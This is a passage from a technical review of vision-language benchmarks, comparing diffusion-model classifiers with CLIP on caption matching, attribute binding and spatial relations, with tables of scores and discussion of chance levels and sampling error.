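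*RFMI* (2025) extends the mutual-information estimate to models trained with flow matching and applies it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The method generates images, keeps those with high pointwise mutual information with their prompts, and fine-tunes the model on them. The fine-tuned model followed prompts more closely without losing image quality, so the score must be higher for better-matching images at least some of the time. But all the candidates came from the model itself, and an average improvement doesn't show how often the correct image would score higher than one with the opposite arrangement.

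Jeong and colleagues could have filled the gap by comparing images under the same caption in their study of Stable Diffusion 3. Five of its ten benchmarks, including Winoground, have two images and two captions per item, but on these they only checked whether the model picks the right caption for each image. They already computed the errors for all four image-caption pairings of each item, so one more run per image with an empty caption would be enough to get the normalised image scores.

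## Choosing a test and reading its result

A benchmark is a fixed collection of items on which researchers compare models. For matching scores, each item contains at least one picture and at least one wrong caption, usually a hard negative. A high score may have little to do with how objects are arranged, because many wrong captions mention an object that isn't in the picture, and a scorer can reject those without detecting the arrangement.

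### What each benchmark changes

Jeong and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion on the ten benchmarks described here. Five of them show one picture with several captions.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) for *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. They cropped photographs with labelled objects to the smallest box that holds two of the objects, then swapped the objects or their properties in the caption. This gave 23,937 items on relations and 28,748 on attributes. Two further tasks shuffle the words of human-written captions in four ways.

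CLEVR binding uses computer-drawn spheres, cubes and cylinders. Its captions swap two sizes or two colours, and both versions are equally plausible. However, researchers draw their own pictures for each paper, and Krojer and colleagues warn that their CLEVR scores are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) pairs everyday photographs with wrong captions that ChatGPT wrote by replacing, adding or swapping a detail. Only 912 of the 7,512 items swap two objects or two attributes. The other 88 per cent change what the caption mentions, so the overall average mostly measures how well a model recognises content.

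What'sUp, from *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), comes closer to the blocks, with sets of photographs that show the same two objects in different positions. SPEC does something similar with synthetic images and also varies size and number.

Each item in the other five benchmarks has two images and two captions, with each caption correct for only one image. For Winoground, experts wrote the captions and found photographs to match. COLA swaps attributes between objects. VisMin uses image generators to change one detail of a picture, while EqBen includes neighbouring video frames as well as rendered and generated scenes. MMVP consists of image pairs that CLIP encodes almost identically although they visibly differ. Choosing pairs this way puts CLIP at a disadvantage, so beating CLIP on MMVP is weaker evidence of a diffusion model's ability than it seems.

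In the table, the examples for SPEC, VisMin, EqBen, MMVP and COLA are invented to show the format. For items with two images, the chance level is the probability of guessing the right caption for both.

| Benchmark | Example of two competing captions | Choice | Chance, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" / "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 2 captions, 2 images | 25 |
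| ARO relation | "the horse is eating the grass" / "the grass is eating the horse" | 2 captions | 50 |
| ARO attribution | "the crouched cat and the open door" / "the open cat and the crouched door" | 2 captions | 50 |
| ARO word order | "a blue ball behind a green chair" / the same words shuffled | 5 captions | 20 |
| CLEVR binding | "a large sphere and a small cylinder" / "a small sphere and a large cylinder" | 2 captions | 50 |
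| SugarCrepe | "a man sitting in front of a laptop" / "a man standing in front of a laptop" | 2 captions | 50 |
| What'sUp A and B | "a dog under a table" / "a dog on a table" | 4 captions | 25 |
| SPEC | "a cup to the left of a book" / "a cup to the right of a book" | 2 to 9 captions | 11 to 50 |
| VisMin | "a dog to the left of a bench" / "a dog to the right of a bench" | 2 captions, 2 images | 25 |
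| EqBen | "two balls on the floor" / "three balls on the floor" | 2 captions, 2 images | 25 |
| MMVP | "a dog facing left" / "a dog facing right" | 2 captions, 2 images | 25 |
| COLA | "a white plate and a brown cup" / "a brown plate and a white cup" | 2 captions, 2 images | 25 |

No benchmark matches the blocks exactly. Winoground and ARO relation keep every word of the caption and change only the order, but Winoground's pictures also differ in other ways, and ARO relation's wrong captions are often absurd. What'sUp photographs the same objects in different arrangements, much as a camera above a robot's table would. But its captions differ in the preposition, so a scorer might pass by detecting what "under" usually looks like, without distinguishing which object is under which. A researcher could also use the photographs to test a reward directly, by having the model choose the one that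 matches a fixed caption.

### Text, image and group score

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines three scores for items with two images and two captions. Suppose a model gives these matching scores to the two photographs of the blocks, where R has the red block on top and B has the blue one on top.

| Invented matching scores | "red on blue" | "blue on red" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph R | 9 | 6 |
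| Photograph B | 4 | 5 |

The *text score* compares numbers within a row. R scores higher with "red on blue" (9 against 6) and B with "blue on red" (5 against 4), so the item counts as correct. The *image score* compares numbers within a column. R correctly scores higher than B under "red on blue" (9 against 4), but it also scores higher under "blue on red" (6 against 5), so the item fails. The *group score* requires all four comparisons to be correct, so the item fails there too. Adding 3 to both of B's scores would make the item pass on all three scores without changing which caption scores higher for B.

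Guessing gets 25 per cent on both the text score and the image score. For the group score, both numbers on the diagonal from top left to bottom right must exceed both of the others. Four random numbers can be ordered in 24 ways, 4 of which meet this condition, so guessing gets 16.7 per cent.

Score names differ between papers. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) define "image score" as choosing the caption for each image, which Thrush and colleagues call the text score.

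A text score far below 25 per cent means that the model gives the same caption the higher score for both pictures. All five CLIP models in Jeong and colleagues' study have text scores of 8 or 9 per cent on VisMin's relation items.

### Captions that give the answer away

A reader can tell without seeing the image that "the horse is eating the grass" is a more likely caption than "the grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues tested two programs that never receive the image: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On nine of ten existing benchmark tasks, choosing the caption with the higher rating did better than the best of 17 CLIP models.

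The flaw also made progress look greater than it was. A popular remedy for CLIP's weakness was training it to reject altered captions. On rule-made captions with one word replaced, this raised accuracy from 77.1 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.5, about the human level. On SugarCrepe's more natural captions of the same type, it raised accuracy only from 84.8 to 88.3. Most of the gain on the rule-made captions apparently came from learning to spot odd captions.

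For SugarCrepe, people first removed any caption written by ChatGPT that happened to fit the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then discarded items until the right and wrong captions had matching distributions of plausibility and grammar ratings, which lowered both blind programs' accuracy to 50 per cent.

Other blind programs still succeeded. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a small model to predict captions and tested it on SugarCrepe without the pictures. Its best version got 82.4 per cent of items right, compared with 72.9 per cent for CLIP, which had the pictures. On object swaps, the item type most similar to the blocks, the small model scored 74.4 per cent and CLIP scored 61.4 per cent.

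Length was part of the problem, because a wrong caption that mentions an extra object is longer, and the total probability a language model gives to a sentence usually falls with every added word. On those items, LLaMA2-13B chose correctly 92 per cent of the time when Udandarao and colleagues used the total probability, but only 16 per cent of the time when they used the average per token. Filtering with one model doesn't solve this, because other models use different clues. A 50 per cent baseline is therefore too low for SugarCrepe, and it is fairer to compare a result with the score of a model given only the captions.

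Items with two images avoid most of the problem. A blind scorer ranks the same caption higher for both pictures, so it gets every such item wrong and its text score is exactly zero. Udandarao and colleagues therefore recommend scoring several images and captions together. A subtler clue could remain if one picture in each pair is a photograph and the other an edited copy, because a model might match the odder caption with the odder picture.

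### Whether a denoising score benefits from implausible captions

The matching score estimates the probability of the picture given the caption, which ought to protect it from these shortcuts. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(c \mid x) = \log p(x \mid c) + \log p(c) - \log p(x).$$

For a fixed picture $x$, $\log p(x)$ is the same for every caption $c$. A blind language model estimates $\log p(c)$, the plausibility of the caption on its own. A captioning model scores $p(c \mid x)$, which includes the caption's plausibility, and so benefits from it. A diffusion classifier estimates only $\log p(x \mid c)$, so an absurd caption that describes the picture correctly should not get a lower score for being absurd.

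ARO's word-order tasks give some support for this. Fluency alone is almost enough to identify the original caption in these tasks, yet Jeong and colleagues' diffusion classifiers picked it only 16 to 34 per cent of the time, when guessing would get 20 per cent. Their CLIP models picked it 33 to 59 per cent of the time, though part of that lead may come from fluency rather than the picture.

However, the protection holds only for an ideal network. A real network is trained on few captions about grass eating horses, so its text encoder may produce unusual vectors for such a caption, and these could raise the denoising error for any picture. The caption's plausibility would then indirectly affect the score. Kong and colleagues' higher ARO result with their second estimator may be an example of this.

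A simple control is to run the diffusion classifier on a benchmark's caption pairs with unrelated photographs in place of the original ones. If it still chooses the caption marked correct much more than half the time, something other than the match between caption and photograph is raising its score on that benchmark.

### Winoground items that test something else

Winoground avoids the problem of blind guessing, but Diwan and colleagues went through all 400 items and found that many require more than matching words to an arrangement. One item requires reading French in the picture to tell hot from cold, and another depends on the fact that lizards are cold-blooded. In 38 items, a decisive detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's image score on those items is zero.

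*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites counts by Diwan and colleagues showing that 19.5 per cent of items need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent have unusual wording, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat. Some items are easier than intended because the swap changes a word's meaning and not the arrangement, as when "banana split" becomes a banana that someone has split. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on this last group. Diwan and colleagues set aside every item with such a complication, leaving 171 that test composition directly.

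In another test, CLIP ranked all 800 Winoground captions for each image. A model that recognised everything in a picture but ignored word order would always rank the two competing captions highest. CLIP had the right caption in its top two for only 47.9 per cent of images, so on more than half of them, ignoring word order can't have been its only problem. A low Winoground score by itself therefore can't show that a model ignores arrangement.

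The items most like a robot's camera images pair two photographs from the same photo session, usually with the same people, background and lighting. On these items, the CLIP model that Thrush and colleagues tested scored 8.7 per cent for text and zero for images, while people scored over 90 on both. On the whole benchmark, people scored 89.5 per cent for text and 88.5 for images. These figures probably understate human ability, because the crowd workers saw one picture and one caption at a time and answered whether they matched. They could not say that an ambiguous caption fitted one picture better than the other.

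### How small a difference the items can detect

If a model is right on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a Winoground text score of 35 per cent, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65/400} = 0.024$, or 2.4 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 30 to 40. Thrush and colleagues used a rougher method, splitting the items into four groups. Their interval for CLIP's score of 30.75 runs from 25.0 to 36.5, so the score is only just distinguishable from the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

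Many comparisons use far fewer items. Jeong and colleagues' EqBen scores differ by multiples of 5 points, which implies 20 items per task, and their MMVP scores differ by multiples of a fifteenth. The table gives the standard error at an accuracy of 50 per cent, where it is largest.

| Test | Items | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| ARO relation | 23,937 | 0.3 |
| Winoground, all | 400 | 2.5 |
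| SugarCrepe, object swaps | 246 | 3.2 |
| Winoground, direct tests of composition | 171 | 3.8 |
| EqBen, one task | 20 | 11 |
| MMVP, one task | 15 | 13 |

On an MMVP task, a model that scores 47 per cent and one that scores 27 per cent differ by only three items. With eight models and nine such tasks, some large gaps will appear by chance. ARO has enough items to make sampling error almost zero, but that doesn't fix the problem of absurd captions.

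Two models are usually tested on the same items, so it is better to compare them item by item, for the same reason that competing captions should share their noise. Only items that exactly one model gets right affect the difference in their scores. If one model alone is right on $b$ of the $n$ items and the other alone on $c$, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Jeong and colleagues report a Winoground text score of 36 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 34 for the best CLIP model, a gap of about eight items. If exactly one model was right on 100 of the 400 items, which is a guess, the standard error would be 2.5 points. That is larger than the lead, which would then be no real evidence that Stable Diffusion is better. An exact calculation needs the results for each item, which papers rarely include.

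### The design of the ten-benchmark study

Jeong and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 study is the broadest test of diffusion classifiers so far. It covers 33 tasks from the ten benchmarks and compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-m with five CLIP models, three from OpenAI and two larger ones from the open-source OpenCLIP project.

Every diffusion model scores each caption at 30 timesteps. On images the diffusion models generated, using 100 timesteps mostly gave higher accuracy, so the main results are probably a little below the accuracy the models can reach. CLIP receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, the two older diffusion models 512 by 512, and Stable Diffusion 3-m 1,024 by 1,024. This difference in size could matter when the right caption depends on a small detail.

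Jeong and colleagues sort most tasks into four categories: object, attribute, position and counting. They put the tests closest to reversed captions in a separate group called "complex relation", which includes ARO's relation and word-order tasks, SugarCrepe's relation items and most of Winoground. To judge whether matching scores distinguish reversed captions, a reader therefore needs the results for that group as well as the four headline averages.

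Those averages are also hard to interpret. The position category combines 14 tasks whose chance levels range from 11 to 50 per cent, and it gives a 15-item MMVP task as much weight as a set of What'sUp photographs. Guessing would average about 33 per cent over the 14 tasks, while the largest CLIP model averages 30 per cent. It is much more useful to compare each task's result with its own chance level.

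### What it means to beat CLIP

The study's results for the five CLIP models show how well contrastive models performed in 2025. The numbers for items with two images are text scores.

| Test | Chance, % | Five CLIP models, % |
|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, objects | 50 | 84–92 |
| VisMin, objects | 25 | 80–91 |
| VisMin, attributes | 25 | 72–85 |
| SPEC, counting | 11 | 25–47 |
| COLA | 25 | 34–44 |
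| ARO attribution | 50 | 61–64 |
| Winoground | 25 | 27–34 |
| What'sUp A | 25 | 26–34 |
| SPEC, relative position | 25 | 28–30 |
| ARO relation | 50 | 50–53 |
| CLEVR, colour binding | 50 | 49–53 |
| VisMin, relations | 25 | 8–9 |

CLIP does well when the captions differ in what the picture contains, but it is close to chance or worse when they differ only in how the same things are arranged. Beating CLIP on tests of arrangement therefore shows little more than that a model does better than chance.

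Better models than CLIP were already available in 2022. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' tests, BLIP, which can process the picture and the caption together, scored 88 per cent on ARO attribution, while CLIP scored 62. On Winoground, Thrush and colleagues measured a text score of 38.0 per cent for UNITER, a joint model from 2020, about the same as the 37.5 that Krojer and colleagues reported for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Another joint model, FLAVA, had an image score of 20.5 per cent, about twice the 10.2 that Stable Diffusion got even with normalisation. Diffusion classifiers beat some CLIP models on Winoground's text score, but they did not advance the state of the art.

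However, joint processing did not guarantee spatial understanding. Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models on What'sUp and its companion sets, and all did poorly. One of them, a version of BLIP trained to answer questions about pictures, came close to human accuracy on a standard question-answering benchmark but got only 56 per cent on theirs.

The relevant competitors in 2026 are multimodal language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. Researchers are still studying how they represent position, and *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) investigates this in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. Multimodal language models very probably do better than any CLIP model in the table, but Jeong and colleagues' study includes none of them, so it can't show how far diffusion classifiers are from the best available scorer.

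*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* points out that text-generating models are awkward to test on Winoground because they don't directly produce a matching score. One could get a score by asking the model whether the caption fits the picture and recording the probability of "yes." Using the probability of the caption itself would again give plausible sentences an advantage. Showing the model both pictures at once would make the comparison unfair, because a diffusion classifier has the harder task of scoring each picture separately. A reward also requires separate scoring, because the program must score each camera image as it arrives.

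## Matching attributes to the right objects

A caption can be wrong even if every word in it applies to something in the picture. For example, "a blue sphere and a yellow cube" is wrong for a picture of a yellow sphere and a blue cube. *Attribute binding* means assigning each property to the object that has it. Early tests suggested that diffusion models can do this and that CLIP can't, but later tests support that claim only for a narrow range of captions.

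### Rendered scenes with two objects

Clark and Jaini tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP ViT-L/14 on computer-drawn pictures of two objects that differ in shape and colour. Each task had 1,000 two-choice items.

Some captions describe both objects, and the wrong caption swaps a property between them. For a yellow sphere and a blue cube, the choice is between "a yellow sphere and a blue cube" and "a blue sphere and a yellow cube". Other captions describe only one object, and the wrong caption includes a property of the other object, so the choice is between "a yellow sphere" and either "a yellow cube" or "a blue sphere". The table gives two figures for these single-object tasks because the wrong caption can change either the shape or the colour. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time in every task.

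| Properties to match, % correct | Imagen, both objects | Stable Diffusion, both | CLIP, both | Imagen, one object | Stable Diffusion, one | CLIP, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 100 | 85 | 54 | 66, 73 | 65, 59 | 52, 53 |
| Shape and size | 99 | 63 | 52 | 48, 51 | 48, 52 | 51, 50 |
| Colour and size | 86 | 59 | 48 | 54, 54 | 52, 48 | 51, 48 |
| Shape and position | 74 | 49 | 50 | 51, 52 | 50, 50 | 48, 51 |
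| Colour and position | 72 | 53 | 49 | 49, 49 | 51, 49 | 50, 49 |
| Size and position | 69 | 54 | 51 | 50, 54 | 49, 49 | 50, 48 |

With 1,000 items, any score between about 46 and 54 per cent is compatible with guessing, and all of CLIP's scores fall in that range. CLIP does recognise the colours and shapes themselves. It chose the right caption 94 per cent of the time when the wrong one mentioned a colour absent from the picture, and 91 per cent of the time when the wrong one mentioned an absent shape.

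Imagen beats chance on every row when the captions describe both objects. When they describe only one, it clearly beats chance only for shape and colour. Stable Diffusion matches shapes with colours fairly well, is weak on size, and does no better than chance on position.

For the red and blue blocks, the row on colour and position matters most. Both blocks have the same shape, so matching colour to shape doesn't help, and a scorer has to match each colour to a position. For left and right, Imagen did this correctly 72 per cent of the time and Stable Diffusion 53 per cent.

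### Why describing both objects makes the task easier

When captions described only one object, Imagen often chose the colour of the larger object in the picture, even when the caption was about the smaller one. Clark and Jaini suspect that this comes from the high noise levels, where the network can barely detect colours. A caption that names the colour of a large region would then reduce the error there, even if it assigns that colour to the wrong shape.

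Suppose a picture shows a small yellow sphere and a large blue cube. With invented numbers, the word "yellow" might reduce the denoising error on the sphere by 3 points, while "blue" might raise it by 2 but reduce the error on the cube by 8. The error is summed over the whole picture, so the wrong caption, "a blue sphere", reduces it by 6 points, and the correct one, "a yellow sphere", reduces it by only 3. If both captions mention both colours, each gets most of the benefit of "blue", so that benefit largely cancels. The remaining difference depends more on which colour goes with which shape.

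The order of words in the captions may also let a scorer pass without connecting colour to shape. Clark and Jaini list properties from left to right where they can, so a correct caption gives both properties in that order, while a wrong caption gives one of them from right to left. A scorer could therefore pass by associating the first-mentioned colour with the left side of the picture. This probably doesn't explain Stable Diffusion's 85 per cent, since the same model was at chance when the captions spelled out "left" and "right". It could explain a little of Imagen's success.

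### The text encoder and cross-attention

Imagen encodes captions with the text-only language model T5, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP's text encoder. Clark and Jaini think T5 may account for part of Imagen's lead. They note that replacing T5 with CLIP's encoder gave Imagen's developers worse pictures for prompts with specific colours or positions. DALL-E 2, which uses CLIP's encoder, also binds attributes less well than GLIDE, an older OpenAI generator whose text encoder was trained with the rest of the model. But comparing Imagen with Stable Diffusion can't isolate the encoder's effect, because Imagen's first stage also has more than twice as many parameters, was trained on different data and works on pixels.

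The evidence for cross-attention is better. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 85 per cent on shape and colour, whereas CLIP ViT-L/14, whose text encoder it uses, scored 54. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to match colours with shapes. CLIP reduces that output to a single vector to compute its score, while cross-attention uses the vectors of all the words. But the two models were also trained on different images with different goals, so cross-attention may not explain the whole difference.

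A T5 encoder doesn't guarantee a good score. Stable Diffusion 3-m has one in addition to two CLIP encoders, but it scored only 57 per cent in tests by Jeong and colleagues on captions that swap the colours of two rendered objects. Choosing better weights for the timesteps raised its score on this task to 98 per cent, so the model does seem to encode the relevant information.

### Does the advantage over CLIP hold up?

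Krojer and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on their own rendered scenes, where it averaged 67.9 per cent over seven tasks. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 averaged 64.3 per cent and CLIP RN50x64 averaged 59.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that Stable Diffusion outperforms CLIP by a large margin here, but results varied widely between tasks.

Stable Diffusion scored 84.5 per cent on captions that swap the colours of two objects, close to its score in Clark and Jaini's experiment. It scored only 54.7 and 56.8 per cent on captions that describe one object. It was worse than CLIP RN50x64 at recognising which colours were present (89.1 against 96.3). Nearly all of its lead over that model comes from the tasks with swapped colours (84.5 against 53.0) and swapped sizes (61.1 against 35.5).

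CLIP's 35.5 per cent on swapped sizes is well below chance, so part of the gap exists because this CLIP model systematically chose the wrong caption. Other CLIP models don't do this. Jeong and colleagues got 35 per cent for the same model on the same kind of task, but 70 per cent for CLIP ViT-L/14, which is higher than any of their three diffusion models. The diffusion models' advantage on colours holds against all five of their CLIP models, but on sizes it depends on which CLIP model is used.

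Diffusion models have a smaller lead on photographs. On ARO attribution, where captions swap properties between two objects in a photograph, Krojer and colleagues report 62.9 per cent for Stable Diffusion, 62.7 for CLIP RN50x64 and 59.2 for OpenCLIP. The 0.2-point difference between Stable Diffusion and CLIP RN50x64 is smaller than the sampling error, even on a benchmark this large. All three models score far below BLIP.

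The attribute category in the study by Jeong and colleagues combines twelve tasks. The table leaves out three with only 15 or 20 items.

| Attribute task, % correct | Chance | SD 1.5 | SD 2.0 | SD 3-m | Five CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, colours of two objects swapped | 50 | 63 | 81 | 57 | 49–53 |
| CLEVR, one object described (two tasks) | 50 | 55, 57 | 57, 59 | 51, 51 | 49–53 |
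| COLA | 25 | 47 | 50 | 43 | 34–44 |
| ARO attribution | 50 | 62 | 63 | 56 | 61–64 |
| SugarCrepe, attributes | 50 | 70 | 75 | 67 | 66–75 |
| VisMin, attributes | 25 | 73 | 70 | 57 | 72–85 |
| CLEVR, which colour is present | 50 | 84 | 85 | 63 | 94–99 |
| CLEVR, which shape is present | 50 | 84 | 88 | 59 | 79–100 |

The twelve tasks in this category mix binding with plain recognition. Averaged across all of them, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scores about 69 per cent and the largest CLIP model about 68, so the early advantage seems to disappear. Stable Diffusion 2.0 is ahead on COLA and on the rendered scenes that require binding. CLIP is ahead on VisMin and on the last two rows, which only require detecting that a property is missing. ARO attribution is an exception because it requires binding, yet the two models are level. Stable Diffusion 3-m, the best image generator of the three, scores worst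 on nearly every task in the table.

In a harder test of colours from the same study, Jeong and colleagues had each diffusion model generate pictures from prompts such as "a red dog and a yellow cat" and kept those that three people judged correct. The model then had to pick the right caption for each picture from up to 100 combinations of colours. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-m picked correctly for 83, 88 and 95 per cent of their own pictures, but for only 42 to 63 per cent of pictures from one of the other models.

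The fairest comparison with CLIP uses the 252 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3-m, scored by models that did not generate them. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0 got 58 and 63 per cent, while the CLIP models got 36 to 55 per cent. This is evidence that the diffusion models are better at matching colours to objects, though their lead over the best CLIP model is modest.

### New combinations of familiar colours and shapes

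A model might match "red" with "cube" because red cubes were common in its training data, and fail on a combination that was absent from it. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (Pearson, Wray and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by withholding combinations during training. The paper extended the Concept Binding Benchmark, a set of rendered scenes, to four shapes and eight colours. For example, a model might train on red spheres and grey cubes and then have to recognise red cubes.

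The comparison covered CLIP, a diffusion classifier built on Stable Diffusion, and ViLT, a model that processes image patches and words together in a single transformer. Each model was tested as released and after fine-tuning on 20 to 40 pictures per label. The fine-tuning used only correct labels, because the method chosen for Stable Diffusion can't learn from wrong ones.

The fine-tuned diffusion classifier did best when the picture showed a single object and the models had to choose from every combination of colour and shape. It got 99.5 per cent right on new combinations, compared with 91.2 per cent for CLIP and 77.2 per cent for ViLT. ViLT often made mistakes such as calling a cyan cone blue.

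In the two-object task, the correct label describes one of the two objects, the kind of caption on which Clark and Jaini's models did worst. An easier version offers three labels, and the wrong ones need not pair one object's colour with the other's shape. On new combinations, the fine-tuned models scored 99 per cent (ViLT), 80 per cent (CLIP) and 73 per cent (diffusion classifier). The harder version offers five labels, two of which do pair one object's colour with the other's shape. Random guessing gets 20 per cent. A scorer that recognises every colour and shape but can't tell which belong together would usually rule out the two unrelated labels and guess among the other three, which gets about 33 per cent.

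| Two objects, five labels, % correct | Trained combinations, before → after fine-tuning | New combinations, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 22 → 75 | 34 → 23 |
| ViLT | 33 → 100 | 29 → 83 |
| Diffusion classifier | 35 → 52 | 39 → 73 |

Before fine-tuning, all three models scored close to 33 per cent or below. The diffusion classifier's 35 and 39 per cent are therefore weak evidence of binding, which fits the low scores for single-object captions in the earlier studies. Fine-tuning made CLIP worse on new combinations, so CLIP apparently memorised its training labels. The diffusion classifier improved more on new combinations than on trained ones. It isn't clear why. A model that had learnt a general rule for binding should not fail on half of the familiar cases. ViLT did much better than both, so generating images doesn't seem to be necessary for learning to bind colours to shapes.

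Pearson and colleagues ran a similar test with labels such as "cube left sphere". Given five labels to choose from, two of which reversed the arrangement, the fine-tuned diffusion classifier was right 35 per cent of the time on trained combinations and 38 per cent on new ones. Fine-tuned CLIP scored 72 and 35 per cent, but its score on new combinations varied by 16 points between training runs. On new combinations, both models therefore did about as well as a scorer that recognises the shapes but ignores their arrangement. Pearson and colleagues describe ViLT as hardly better than chance. However, three of the four numbers they print for its fine-tuned version repeat those of the original model, shifted by one column, so its actual scores are uncertain.

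The easier version with three labels would have hidden the problem. The diffusion classifier scored 87 per cent on new combinations in that version and CLIP scored 94, because a model could rule out most wrong labels by their shapes. The fine-tuned Stable Diffusion showed the same weakness when it generated pictures. Given prompts with a cylinder and a cone, it put the cylinder on the left, where it had been in training, even when the prompt placed it on the right.

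### Measuring which way a model errs

A model that attaches the eggplant's colour to the carrot makes a different mistake from one that picks a colour found nowhere in the picture. Fathi and colleagues separate the two in a benchmark called ASOB-Bench. Each picture shows two objects, and captions such as "an orange carrot and another object" name only one of them. If $a$ is the share of items on which a model picks the right attribute and $b$ the share on which it picks the other object's attribute, the misbinding score is

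$$M = \frac{b - a + 1}{2}.$$

A score of 0 means the model always matches an object to its own attribute, 1 means it always chooses the other object's attribute, and guessing gives 0.5. Fathi and colleagues took the formula from earlier work on CLIP-like models and applied it to Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. The natural-colour pictures show real fruit and vegetables. For the unnatural colours and the five other attributes, they generated images of single objects with DALL-E 3 and placed them side by side.

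| Attribute | Diffusion: right, % | Diffusion: other object's, % | OpenCLIP: right, % | OpenCLIP: other object's, % | Misbinding, diffusion | Misbinding, OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, natural | 21.2 | 64.0 | 11.2 | 86.7 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Colour, unnatural | 61.5 | 33.9 | 61.9 | 36.1 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Characteristic part | 11.2 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 60.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Material | 7.9 | 15.6 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
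| Shape | 55.4 | 44.6 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Size | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 66.2 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 51.3 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The diffusion classifier has the lower misbinding score in every row. But in Fathi and colleagues' own results, OpenCLIP has higher two-object accuracy for material, at 25.9 per cent against 7.9, and for unnatural colours, by a negligible 0.4 points. These results contradict their claim that the diffusion classifier is more accurate in all seven categories, which they take as proof that it really binds better.

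The formula can give misleading scores, for example on the material items. The diffusion classifier chose an attribute that belongs to neither object on about 76 per cent of these items. Such answers count towards neither $a$ nor $b$, so they pull the score towards 0.5 and make a model that misbinds look less biased. Among the answers that named one of the two materials, the diffusion classifier was right 34 per cent of the time and OpenCLIP 37 per cent.

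The last three rows call for similar caution. The two shares add up to 100 per cent, so the models evidently had only two options, and guessing would be right half the time. The diffusion classifier's scores of 55.4, 53.3 and 48.7 per cent are close to 50. OpenCLIP's are far below 50, so it is consistently biased towards the wrong answer. The diffusion classifier avoids that bias, but it shows no clear ability to bind size and temperature to the right objects.

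### Where the error falls

When the objects had their natural colours, such as an orange carrot beside a purple eggplant, both models usually preferred "a purple carrot and another object". The reason is probably similar to the one for Imagen's preference for the larger object's colour. "Carrot" already implies orange, so adding "orange" gives the network little new information, while adding "purple" helps it with the eggplant.

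Fathi and colleagues looked for this effect by denoising a picture for one step under each caption and mapping where the result differed from the original. On natural pictures, the differences were concentrated on the eggplant, whichever colour the caption gave the carrot. On pictures with unnatural colours, the differences were concentrated on the carrot. They conclude that misbinding comes from learnt associations between objects and colours, and that the error falls on the right object once those associations no longer apply.

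The higher accuracy on unnatural colours does not prove correct binding, though. If the carrot is purple and the eggplant orange, the same shortcut favours the right caption, because "purple" and "carrot" together account for both colours in the picture. The attention for the word "carrot" followed the caption's colour on both kinds of picture, which is a further reason for doubt.

Denoising all the way, instead of for one step, makes the effect visible in the picture. Fathi and colleagues started from a scene with a table and a round clock and used the caption "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. When the caption omitted the word "square", the clock stayed as it was. This is a single example, but it rules out the explanation that the clock is simply hard to reconstruct.

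Part of the measured bias may come from the choice of timesteps. For the attribute tasks, Fathi and colleagues used only timesteps 800 to 999, because earlier work had found that these improve accuracy on attributes. Their maps show that on natural pictures the error shifts to the wrong object from about timestep 600 upwards, most strongly near 800. Stable Diffusion 3 also misbinds natural colours, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 2.

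### The effect of wording

Clark and Jaini tried more elaborate captions for their rendered scenes, such as ones that begin by calling the picture a computer rendering, and found that they made little difference. Wording mattered much more in the fruit pictures. Fathi and colleagues compared twelve phrasings of the same caption on a subset of the natural-colour pictures, and the diffusion classifier's misbinding score ranged from 60.5 to 82.0 out of 100, where higher is worse.

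| Caption template, filled in for an orange carrot | Misbinding score |
|---|---|
| "a carrot colored orange alongside another object" | 82.0 |
| "in this picture, the color of the carrot is orange" | 78.0 |
| "a carrot with orange coloring in a multi-object scene" | 72.5 |
| "an orange carrot and another object" (used in the main tests) | 68.0 |
| "an orange carrot" | 62.5 |
| "an orange carrot in a complex scene" | 60.5 |

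All twelve scores are above 50, so the bias appears with every template, but its size depends on the phrasing. The three worst templates are the only ones that put the colour after the fruit, and the nine that put it directly before the fruit all score between 60.5 and 68.5. The twelve scores span 21.5 points, more than the 16-point gap between the diffusion classifier and OpenCLIP on natural colours. Fathi and colleagues report these scores only for the diffusion classifier, so a different template might narrow or widen that gap.

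## Spatial relations and counting

Jeong and colleagues conclude from their ten benchmarks that diffusion classifiers excel at position and underperform at counting. This is true relative to CLIP, but when compared with guessing, most of the position scores are poor, and the two older versions of Stable Diffusion do better at counting than at position on the larger test sets.

### Position scores and their chance levels

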